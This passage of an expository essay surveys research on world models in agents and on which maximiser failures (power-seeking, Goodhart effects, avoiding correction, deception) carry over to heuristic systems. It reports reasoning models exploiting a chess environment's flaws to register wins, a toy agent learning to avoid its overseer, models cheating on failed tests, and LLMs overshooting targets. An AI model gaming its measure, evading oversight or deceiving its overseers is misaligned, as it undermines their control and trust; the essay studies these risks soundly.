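| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Red |

As we raise k, the best possible agent switches from blue to red at 3, so the door must open with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. Otherwise the switch would come at a different k. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be only about 0.01 wide. To find the range, we only need to know which button the robot would press first for each value of k, without looking inside it or watching it push the door.

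An imperfect agent can press the wrong button only when the two chances are similar. With δ = 0.1, it could choose a 48% chance over a 52% chance, but not 35% over 65%.

Each push involves two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the right result, and pressing the button adds one more, so ten pushes have a depth of 21. To estimate one probability, Richens and colleagues need the agent to be good only at a small family of bets like these, not at every possible goal.

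This avoids the problem with the rock, whose utility function anyone could write down after the fact. Some older theorems fit both a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues point out that this may be possible even for an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem recovers the true probabilities, and it requires the agent to win bets. A robot that always pressed red would have less than a 3% chance of success at k = 0, when blue would give it 97%.

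They make a similar criticism of the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that the best controller always responds to the same state with the same action. But a controller that takes the same action in every state meets this condition, and it contains no information about what its actions do.

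### Recovering a model from a policy

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities using only the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

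Deeper goals helped mainly with the experienced agents. Increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced their average error from 0.066 to 0.031, but reduced the least experienced agents' error only from 0.171 to 0.155. We should expect this, because deeper goals can't extract knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

The procedure worked well on average, even though all the agents failed completely at some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them. However, the agents were planners from the start, and each chose its actions by consulting an explicit model it had learned. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has, but not that an agent trained without a model will acquire one.

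### Agents that care only about the next step

Theorem 2 covers *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action. Even if the agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy can't be used to narrow the range of any transition probability.

Suppose two buttons are equally likely to light a lamp, and the agent presses the left one. This is optimal whether each button works 0%, 60% or 100% of the time, so we can't tell from the agent's choice how often either works. The proof extends this to every optimal myopic agent. Such an agent's choices would also be optimal in any world where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

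"Myopic" describes the agent's goals here, not how it calculates. The Q-learner in the row of cells never looks more than one step ahead, but its stored values include rewards several steps away, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it. A simple thermostat is a better example of a myopic agent, since it only has to respond to the current temperature.

The two theorems therefore divide the heuristic row of the earlier table. Rules that deal with the next step can be perfect without containing a model. But a stack of heuristics that can achieve many different goals, each taking a long series of steps, must contain a lot of information about what its actions do. This is true even of an impossibly large lookup table. We could work out the probability by looking up which button the table selects for each bet on the door, although no single entry contains a probability.

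### Containing a model without planning

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conference version of their paper is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need". When we query the lookup table about the door, the table only returns an entry, and we do the inference ourselves.

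The question is hard partly because "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term for video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model. If a world model is enough information to predict what follows each action, the enormous table has one. But the table isn't a model-based agent, because it doesn't use predictions to choose actions.

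Even when a table contains the same information as a planner's model, it is harder to update, as with the swapped rewards in the row of cells. If oiling the door makes it open 90% of the time, the planner only has to change one probability, while someone would have to rewrite the table entry by entry.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with only one goal. Suppose an agent in the 20-state environment has a single fixed goal and a table with one action for each state. There are 5²⁰ such tables, so the agent's table can hold at most about 46 bits of information. The environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and 46 bits can't specify them with any accuracy.

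The LessWrong commenter's stack of heuristics might pursue a single objective without limit, and a wrapper-mind also has a single final goal. Theorem 1 doesn't show that either system contains a model of the world, unless that system can also achieve many other goals when asked.

But an agent with one goal may have to pursue it in many different circumstances. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent can't keep control of what it values through many kinds of disturbances unless it has learned how the world works. An agent that pursues one objective over unlimited time and space would probably meet many such changes. If it stayed competent throughout, their result would be more relevant to it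 than Theorem 1. A stack of heuristics in a factory where nothing ever changed could do without a model for much longer.

### Coin tosses and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows what state it is in. Two papers from 2026 relax these assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. The condition is needed because a robot could choose between red and blue by tossing a coin. One of the two bets must come true, so the robot would succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. It would meet the requirement for δ = 1/2, but its choices would carry no information about the door.

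Below that limit, a randomising agent must also encode the probabilities, but the bound on the error is higher. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. The number of possible goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, but the agent only needs to choose between two goals at a time, such as "the door opens on each of the next two pushes" and "the door stays shut on each of the next seven".

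The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. The agent needs to know the odds to make its first choice, but after that it can move at random without knowing how to reach the right place. The goals have no deadline, so it will eventually get there and take the right action often enough.

This works because the goals refer to the true states, which means the agent can achieve a goal without realising it. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false.

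Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses bets about future observations to show that the agent needs a certain kind of memory. He requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, which suits agents that fail at some of them. He doesn't try to recover the environment's hidden workings, because different workings can produce the same observations.

Suppose a robot sees someone put a key into one of two identical drawers, each equally likely to be chosen. There is an 80% chance that the key stays there and a 20% chance that somebody moves it to the other drawer. The robot later has to bet on where the key is. If it doesn't remember which drawer it saw the key go into, it will be right 50% of the time, when it could have been right 80% of the time. That is a shortfall of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%. If its average shortfall is any smaller, something inside it must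 differ according to which drawer it saw.

It might remember nothing else about the room. Nayebi emphasises that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. So even a very successful agent may lack information about parts of the world that haven't mattered to its success so far.

### A network that learned to plan

These theorems leave open whether trained systems use what they know to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned from reward over 250 million moves, and its designers hadn't given it an explicit model of the game.

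Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning if it formed possible sequences of future actions, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on the results. They first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the player would next enter the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

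The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, it began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five moves before acting, the routes they read from its activity predicted its later actions more accurately. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement came from further computation.

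They then tried to change the plan. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength. The table shows how often the network solved the puzzle by the long route when they did this at each of its three layers:

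| Route and pattern | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the experiment, changing something inside the network changed its behaviour, so the routes affect what the network does. The theorems can't provide this kind of evidence, because they are about what an observer can work out from a policy. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mostly of individual examples.

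Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning in puzzles where walls appear and disappear. The table copied from a planner would have kept pushing against a new wall. Yet Theorem 1 doesn't require the Sokoban network to contain a model, because the network has only had one kind of goal. Having to solve many different puzzles may have been enough to make planning worthwhile.

This counts against the assumption that training by reward produces only a collection of responses that worked before. But it is compatible with faul_sname's view that training would favour explicit forecasting mainly in toy problems. Sokoban is a toy problem because the result of every move is certain and there is no opponent.

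The network's design may also have helped. It has a block of activity for each square of the board and does several rounds of computation before each move, which suits searching for routes. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design, and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

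## Which failures of maximisers carry over to stacks of heuristics

People worry that a maximiser would gather resources without limit, push a faulty measure of success too far, resist correction and deceive its owners. Most accounts of these failures start with an agent that sees an advantage in behaving this way. A stack of heuristics that doesn't plan can't see such an advantage, but it may still behave the same way if training or selection has favoured rules that produce that behaviour.

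### Keeping options open

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) begins with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can finish with a cherry or an apple.

Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows how three agents fare in each of the six possible orders. The maximiser picks the ending with the highest utility, and the minimiser picks the one with the lowest. The satisficer picks at random among the endings with a utility of at least 3.

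| Cherry | Apple | Death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Survives | Dies | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Survives | Survives | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survives | Dies | 100% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Dies | Survives | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survives | Survives | 50% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Dies | Survives | 50% |

The maximiser survives in four of the six cases, and so does the minimiser, which picks the ending with the lowest utility. The satisficer survives two-thirds of the time on average, as would an agent that ignored the utilities and picked an ending at random. The rates are the same because two of the three endings require Pac-Man to stay alive, and none of these agents treats death differently from the other endings.

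Turner and Tadepalli call a way of choosing *retargetable* if rearranging its settings can redirect it. In Pac-Man, the settings are the utilities. Suppose we can rearrange each setting that leads to death into n settings that lead to survival, never producing the same one twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. Here n is 2, but it would be 500 if survival led to 500 endings. The result also covers quantilisers that start from a uniform base distribution, and any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. Turner and Tadepalli count staying alive as seeking power because a dead Pac-Man has no options left.

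The tendency to stay alive doesn't require an agent to optimise well, but it does depend on what the agent's settings control. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform with five possible moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If the settings determine only the first move, most settings kill the player. If they determine where the player ends up, most settings keep the player alive, because the player can reach many more places by surviving the first move than by dying on it.

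A stack of heuristics may or may not be retargetable. If training can steer it towards whatever earns a reward, it is like the player whose settings determine the destination. Reflexes wired up at random are more like the player whose settings determine only the first move. This holds even if the rules are fixed once training ends, because Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy.

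They expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for video games, can't learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards for objects elsewhere doesn't change what it does. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it has learned to stay in the first room and collect a key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword will make it leave to get the sword.

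### What the counting leaves out

We can't infer how likely an outcome is from the number of settings that favour it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, many more rearrangements of the values favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Thorstad is criticising an earlier theorem about optimal agents, but Turner and Tadepalli's extension of it counts rearrangements in the same way.

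Thorstad also shows that the same method can give a reassuring answer. In the earlier theorem, most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can move around freely and count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most rearrangements favour going there. Objecting that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much like being shut down concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

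Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, instead chooses an agent's desires at random and asks what it would be rational for the agent to do. Given any two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. In decisions with several steps, Gallow finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires and having more choices later, but no bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

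The result about pairs of options is weaker than it looks. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with earning money. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, no plan has an advantage over any other, but the agent still has a 90% chance of starting by earning money. In a discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow defended random desires as the most natural way to interpret the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking, and asked critics which probabilities they would use instead.

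These probabilities matter less for a stack of heuristics. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines convergent goals by what a *random agent* is likely to choose, where a random agent is an expected utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function. But a stack needn't be a maximiser, and training doesn't produce its rules at random. To predict whether it will gather resources, we need to know what its training rewarded. If training rewarded stockpiling, the stack will probably contain rules for stockpiling, even if it has no plan for using the stockpile.

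The theorems about retargeting don't imply that a system would gather enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A stack of heuristics could similarly contain rules against theft alongside its rules for making money.

### Scoring well on a faulty measure

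According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the well-known example of an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The agent received rewards for passing checkpoints, and it learned to go round in circles collecting rewards instead of finishing the race.

We can build a small version of this in the row of cells. Entering cell 5 still gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, but now the agent also gets 1 whenever it enters cell 3. Suppose it is in cell 3 and γ is 0.99. Going straight to cell 5 is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. Stepping out of cell 3 and back again forever is worth

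0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

Q-learning will therefore settle on rules that never finish the race. Two rules, stepping left from cell 3 and right from cell 2, are enough to keep the agent looping. An agent that follows them doesn't look ahead or know that there is a race. With γ = 0.9, however, the loop is worth 4.7 and going to cell 5 is worth 9, so the agent finishes. In this case, the table learned with more weight on future rewards does worse by the designer's standards.

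A designer can get the same result by choosing among finished policies. Suppose there are 10,000 policies for the boat. Of these, 9,900 try to finish the race, and their scores match their true values, which are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other 100 go round in circles and score 20 each, but their true value is 0. The designer ranks all the policies by score and picks one at random from the top of the list.

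| The designer picks from | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All policies | 5.0 |
| The top half | 7.4 |
| The top 10% | 8.6 |
| The top 2% | 5.0 |
| The top 1% | 0 |

Being more selective helps at first because it removes bad racers. But the circling policies score highest, so eventually they are all that is left. If there were only ten of them, the top 1% would still average about 9, and only the top 0.1% would average 0. This happens whether the policies are planners or lookup tables, because the designer looks only at the scores.

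The mathematical results that Maier and colleagues draw on show that stronger selection keeps helping when extreme errors in the measure are less common than extremely good policies, but eventually stops helping or does harm when those errors are more common. In the boat example, every score above 10 is an error, so the strictest selection picks only errors.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't locate the point where selection starts to do harm, because nobody can write down exactly what the developers want. They conclude that nobody should optimise such systems beyond some limit. The mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, so they don't prove that harm is the usual outcome. But they do show that harm can follow a long period of improvement, even if nobody deliberately exploits the measure.

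When a measure has flaws that training never revealed, planning makes them easier to find. Maier and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. By contrast, a chess network that only scores legal moves will make a legal move however badly it is losing.

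### Getting around the manager

David Udell's comparison of ordinary and bold bureaucrats in *Consequentialists* is partly about whether a competent system will accept correction. He begins with a defence of bureaucracy by Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety research. Tallinn argues that people are right to want others to follow rules, even though this makes them less competent, because rule-followers are easier to understand and trust. An office that turns someone away for filling in the pink form instead of the blue one is infuriating, but outsiders can plan around it. A bad manager can also rely on it to follow orders.

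The bold bureaucrats ask for as little paperwork as possible and deal with the rest of the government on the public's behalf. They know who is competent and how to build up favours and call them in, and Udell expects them to use the same skills on an incompetent boss. To the boss, the office would seem to have only been pretending to be loyal.

The commenter's objection that these skills needn't go together seems especially strong for a stack of heuristics, because its rules for handling forms may have nothing in common with its rules for handling managers. Udell himself doubted that anyone could infer much about AI systems from large human organisations.

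Udell's bureaucrats are people who can plan, so the example doesn't show whether fixed rules could do the same. We can check this with the original row of cells, which has a reward of 2 in cell 1, a reward of 10 in cell 5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose an overseer in cell 4 stops nine out of ten runs that get that far. The value of going right from cell 2 then falls from 8.1 to 0.81. Q-learning will settle on going left for the reward of 2, so the agent learns to avoid its overseer even though none of its rules mentions one.

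The agent needed many interrupted runs to learn this. A planner that knew about the overseer could have gone left on its first run. If the overseer appeared only after training, the table would send the agent straight to them. A stack of heuristics can therefore learn to avoid the forms of correction it encountered in training, but it has no particular way to avoid new ones.

A stack of heuristics may also ignore correction because it has no rule for responding to it. If its owner tells the three-rule paperclip machine to stop, it will keep making paperclips, but it won't stop the owner from unplugging it.

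A maximiser may have another reason to resist, because it would achieve less of its current goal if somebody changed that goal. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes supports this idea. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to pursue any goal the agent still has. Whoever is right, this reason can only influence an agent that considers what would happen if its goals changed, which a lookup table doesn't do.

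### Harmless habits that mislead

In his March 2023 LessWrong post *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares of MIRI imagines developers who train an early artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-like abilities, against every hint of deceptiveness. Two difficulties are well known. The developers may be unable to recognise deceptive thoughts inside the system, and so can only punish deceptive outputs. If they do punish the deceptive thoughts they recognise, training may produce thoughts that are still deceptive but harder to read.

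Soares thinks a deeper difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can come from a combination of thought patterns that are each useful and not deceptive by themselves, so training can't easily remove them without making the system less capable in general. According to a commenter's summary of *Deep Deceptiveness*, this leaves developers with two options. They could build an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve, or one that never combines its thought patterns in this way.

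Fixed rules can also combine to mislead people. Suppose one of a delivery firm's rules is to quote customers the time its last delivery took, and another is to deliver the most expensive orders first when it is busy. In busy periods, most of its recent deliveries will be expensive orders that took two days, so it will usually quote two days for a cheap order that takes nine.

Each rule is reasonable, and someone who checked them separately for dishonesty would find nothing wrong. But customers who expect a quick delivery are less likely to cancel. If the owner keeps whichever rules bring in the most revenue, these two will probably stay.

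If somebody bans the misleading quotes, the firm has no rule for finding another way to keep the customers with cheap orders. Further selection for revenue might produce another way, but this would take time and new rules. The system Soares describes, an AGI that combines its abilities as it thinks, could find one immediately.

*Thoughts on solving deep deception*, a response to the essay, agrees that someone can mislead others without thinking about how to deceive them. If developers forbid only explicit thoughts about deception where deception is very useful, they may get an AI that deceives without such thoughts. The post also describes someone who solved a problem by noticing when the thing he wanted to prevent was starting to happen, and stopping it then. The delivery firm could similarly compare its quotes with its actual delivery times, which would work even if the firm didn't understand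 why the quotes were wrong.

It is debatable whether the firm's rules deceive anyone. *AI deception*, a philosophical discussion of language models, uses the term only for cases with some strategic element, and excludes outputs that mislead only by accident. The firm has no strategy, but its errors aren't quite accidents either, because they consistently favour the firm and the rules survive for that reason.

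Another example from online discussion is Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. A commenter argued that an agent can deceive people by making false predictions about its own future behaviour, so inspecting Cicero's internal workings wouldn't reveal any deception. Another commenter thought Cicero wasn't very relevant because its developers had optimised it for a game that requires players to betray each other.

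### New plans and old habits

A stack of heuristics can't invent a plan for a situation that its rules don't cover. Thorstad quotes an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system has given every living person several tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. A planner could arrive at this plan from the goal alone, but a stack made from the routines of existing cancer laboratories couldn't, because no laboratory has a routine that resembles it.

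Fixed rules can keep producing the same response after it has stopped making sense. The copied table, for example, kept pushing against a wall, which wasted only time. But if the repeated response is to consume something, a system could use up enormous amounts of it without having that as a goal.

### Language models that overshot their targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested whether language models can keep quantities near a set point. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each completed 10 runs of 100 steps on every task. At each step, the model received the full history of the run and replied with numbers only.

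In the simplest task, the model controls a level that has a target. The level changes randomly at each step and tends to fall, and the model raises it by eating. The model gets 1 point for every unit it eats. If the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model also loses 10 points for every unit of the difference. Food is unlimited, and when the level is too high, the model can only wait for it to fall.

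Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. They did much worse with two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels for 41 steps, then began to consume too much for the second, which ended 227 units above its target. In another, the second level ended 10,978 units above its target. At step 99 of that run, the model earned 325 points by consuming 325 units for the second level, but lost 109,840 points because that level was so high.

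Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report aggregate scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a LessWrong post about the work, they and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the patterns, because the failures begin at different steps and affect different levels. This is a good reason to show individual runs. But the published examples are runs with clear failures, and some runs went well throughout, so the examples don't show how often the models failed.

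The paper offers four possible explanations:

- **Copying:** the model continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the current situation.
- **Maximising by default:** when uncertain, the model falls back on the assumption that more is always better.
- **Adding up rewards:** training teaches the model to treat different objectives as interchangeable, so it concentrates on one.
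- **Drift:** a long, repetitive task gradually changes the model's internal activity, perhaps in a way that resembles stress or boredom.

In the run that ended 10,978 units above its target, only the final number looks like maximising. Food was unlimited, so a model trying to maximise consumption could have asked for a million units at once. From step 31, GPT-4o mini instead ate 15 units for the second level, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. It reached 80 at step 45, paused for a step to feed the first level, and then continued with 85.

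The model also kept regulating the first level. At step 99 that level was 6 units below its target, and at step 100 the model ate exactly 6 units for it. If the model had treated more as better in general, both levels would have been affected. Copying explains why the second level could follow a growing sequence while the model still responded sensibly to the first.

The same habit can lead to eating too little. In another task, the model harvests potatoes that regrow faster when more of them remain. From step 34 to at least step 100, GPT-4o mini harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in a repeating cycle. By then the stock had reached its maximum of 20. The regrowth formula implies that the model could have taken 5 potatoes at every step without reducing the stock, so a maximiser would have harvested more.

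A fourth task tests the explanation about adding up rewards. The model divides up to 10 units per step between two objectives, and each extra unit is worth less the more the model has already collected for that objective. In one run, GPT-4o mini first split the units 5 and 5, then moved one more unit to the second objective at each step until the split was 0 and 10. It repeated that split for the rest of the run, although it had been told in the instructions that balance was beneficial.

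On the final step, giving all 10 units to the neglected objective would have earned 7.7 points, compared with 0.9 for the one the model chose. The model also kept losing points for the imbalance. A model that treated the objectives as interchangeable might divide the units in any way, but that doesn't explain why the division changed by exactly one unit at a time. It explains the runaway levels even less well, because feeding one level left no less food for the other.

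Drift is harder to assess from the models' answers. Pihlakas and colleagues cite 2026 Anthropic research which found that internal activity associated with desperation can cause a model to cheat after it repeatedly fails software tests. This makes it plausible that internal states have an effect, but the models in *BioBlue* had often been doing well before they went wrong.

Copying is an incomplete explanation too. It has to include continuing a sequence as well as repeating an action, though this is not surprising in a system whose basic training is to predict the next part of a text. It also doesn't explain how the trouble starts. At step 10 of the most extreme run, the second level was already 10 units too high, and the model ate another 10 units for it. Earlier it had eaten 2, 3 and 5 units for that level, so this may have been the start of a pattern or a mistake that the model later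 built on.

Hiding the model's earlier actions would help separate the explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the tasks don't strictly require the history, so a competent model could manage without it. The growing sequences should disappear if the model was copying itself, but it should still overeat if it was maximising by default.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm. He takes such answers as evidence that language models understand that they shouldn't pursue a goal at all costs. In *BioBlue*, GPT-4o mini also seemed to understand set points at the start of its runs, but that didn't always keep it from overshooting them later. Both models tested in *BioBlue* date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so their failures may not be typical of current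 systems.

If copying is the main explanation, GPT-4o mini ate roughly 11,000 units of food for a level that needed about 100, without any objective that the food served. The lack of an objective would not help anyone who relied on the same supply. But the model should be much easier to stop than a maximiser, which would look for more food if somebody locked the store.

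## How other agents exploit the gap between a model and the world

An agent can go wrong by itself wherever there is a *model gap*, a difference between what its model or rules assume and how the world is. Another agent can make this much worse by repeatedly putting the first agent in situations that fall in the gap. For example, GPT-4o mini overate without anyone trying to make it do so, but a shopkeeper who noticed that it kept ordering five units more than last time could have made good money from the habit.

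An agent that compares options chooses the one with the highest estimated value, and each estimate contains some error. Another agent can exploit this by influencing which options the first agent sees, or the signals it bases its estimates on. Even if the errors cancel out across all the options, they may not cancel out across the ones the other agent has picked.

### A seller who knows the buyer's mistakes

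For example, a buyer of second-hand goods might buy anything priced below its estimate of the item's value, with errors that are normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $10. If a seller offers it randomly chosen items at just under its estimates, its gains and losses cancel out on average.

Another seller has 100 items and knows both what each is worth and what the buyer thinks it is worth. This seller offers only the item that the buyer overvalues most. If that is a lamp worth $40 that the buyer values at $65, the seller charges $64.99. The buyer expects to gain a cent but loses $24.99.

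This is a typical result. The buyer loses the largest of 100 random errors, and Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of n draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

For n = 100 this is about 2.5, so the expected loss is 2.5 × $10 = $25.

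| Items the seller can choose from | Buyer's expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 10 | $15 |
| 100 | $25 |
| 10,000 | $39 |
| 1,000,000 | $49 |

The buyer's loss grows slowly with the number of items the seller has, because very large errors are rare. A buyer that reduced the standard deviation of its errors from $10 to $6.50 would lose no more to a seller with 10,000 items than it used to lose to a seller with 100. A seller whose guesses about the buyer's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones can still expect to take half as much as a seller that knows the errors exactly.

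The buyer could bid $25 less than its estimates, but it would miss many honest bargains. It would still lose a little on average, because the seller would sell only when its most overvalued item was overvalued by more than $25.

Consistent preferences don't help. The money pumps that Bales discusses exploit what an agent prefers, whereas this seller exploits what the buyer believes.

### The optimiser's curse

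*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an agent can be disappointed in a similar way even when nobody is working against it. If an agent chooses among three options that are all worth 0, and its estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the agent expects 0.85 and gets 0. With 30 options, it expects about 2 and still gets 0. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest favours options that the agent has overestimated.

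*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post by lukeprog, explains Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy. The agent should treat each estimate as evidence and use Bayes' rule to update its prior expectations. This lowers high estimates, especially unreliable ones.

The correction can change the decision. A commenter imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box's estimate is 50 and is exact. The other nine estimates range from 36 to 60, and each could be wrong by up to 19 coins in either direction. The box marked 60 looks best, but those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so the agent should take the first box. Another commenter had reservations about the correction because it isn't obvious what the agent should expect beforehand.

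The same correction is less effective against a seller. Suppose the true values of the 100 second-hand items vary too, also with a standard deviation of $10, and the buyer knows their average. The right correction is then to move each estimate halfway towards that average. The table shows how far the chosen item falls short of the buyer's estimate, on average:

| Who chooses the item | Uncorrected estimates | Corrected estimates |
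|---|---|---|
| The buyer, by highest estimate | $18 | $0 |
| The seller, by largest overestimate | $25 | $18 |

The seller chooses an item after the buyer has corrected its estimates, so the seller can look for the item whose corrected estimate is most inflated. This will often be a poor item, because the correction raises the buyer's estimates of poor items towards the average.

Large differences between the options' true values also reduce the optimiser's curse, but they don't protect the buyer from the seller. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the numbers from one of their simulations and still found that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. A clearly better option tends to be chosen because it is better, not because its value was overestimated. If the true values of the items had a standard deviation of $30, the buyer's uncorrected disappointment would fall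 from $18 to about $8, but a seller who picked the item with the largest error would still take $25.

### Manheim's five kinds of failure

The seller is one case in a wider classification. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five ways in which agents can end up harming their own interests because of what other agents do:

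| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them didn't anticipate | Fishing fleets each watch only their local stock, and together they make the whole population collapse |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists put effort into competing for grants that they could have put into research |
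| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent seeks out conditions in which the victim's model does badly | A trader makes purchases that fool others into buying, then profits from the change in price |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Somebody posts false reviews on a rating site |
| Goal co-option | An opponent changes the victim's goal, data or output directly | An attacker alters some of the labels that a classifier learns from |

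The first two require neither an enemy nor sophisticated agents. Manheim mentions two bots on Amazon that set their prices by simple fixed rules and drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. If one bot always charges 30% more than the other, and the other always charges 1% less than the first, each round multiplies the price by about 1.29. A $50 book then passes $10 million after 49 rounds. Commenters on the story suggested that customers could exploit such rules by quoting prices that lead a bot to offer a discount.

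The seller with the lamp is practising adversarial optimisation. In Manheim's model, an opponent can succeed with much less knowledge than that seller has, as long as it knows where the victim's estimates are unreliable. Suppose the buyer's estimates of what antiques are worth have errors with a standard deviation of $30. A dealer fills a shop with 100 antiques, all worth the same, and lets the buyer choose one and pay what it thinks the piece is worth. The dealer doesn't know which antique the buyer overvalues most, but the buyer will choose it and overpay by about $75.

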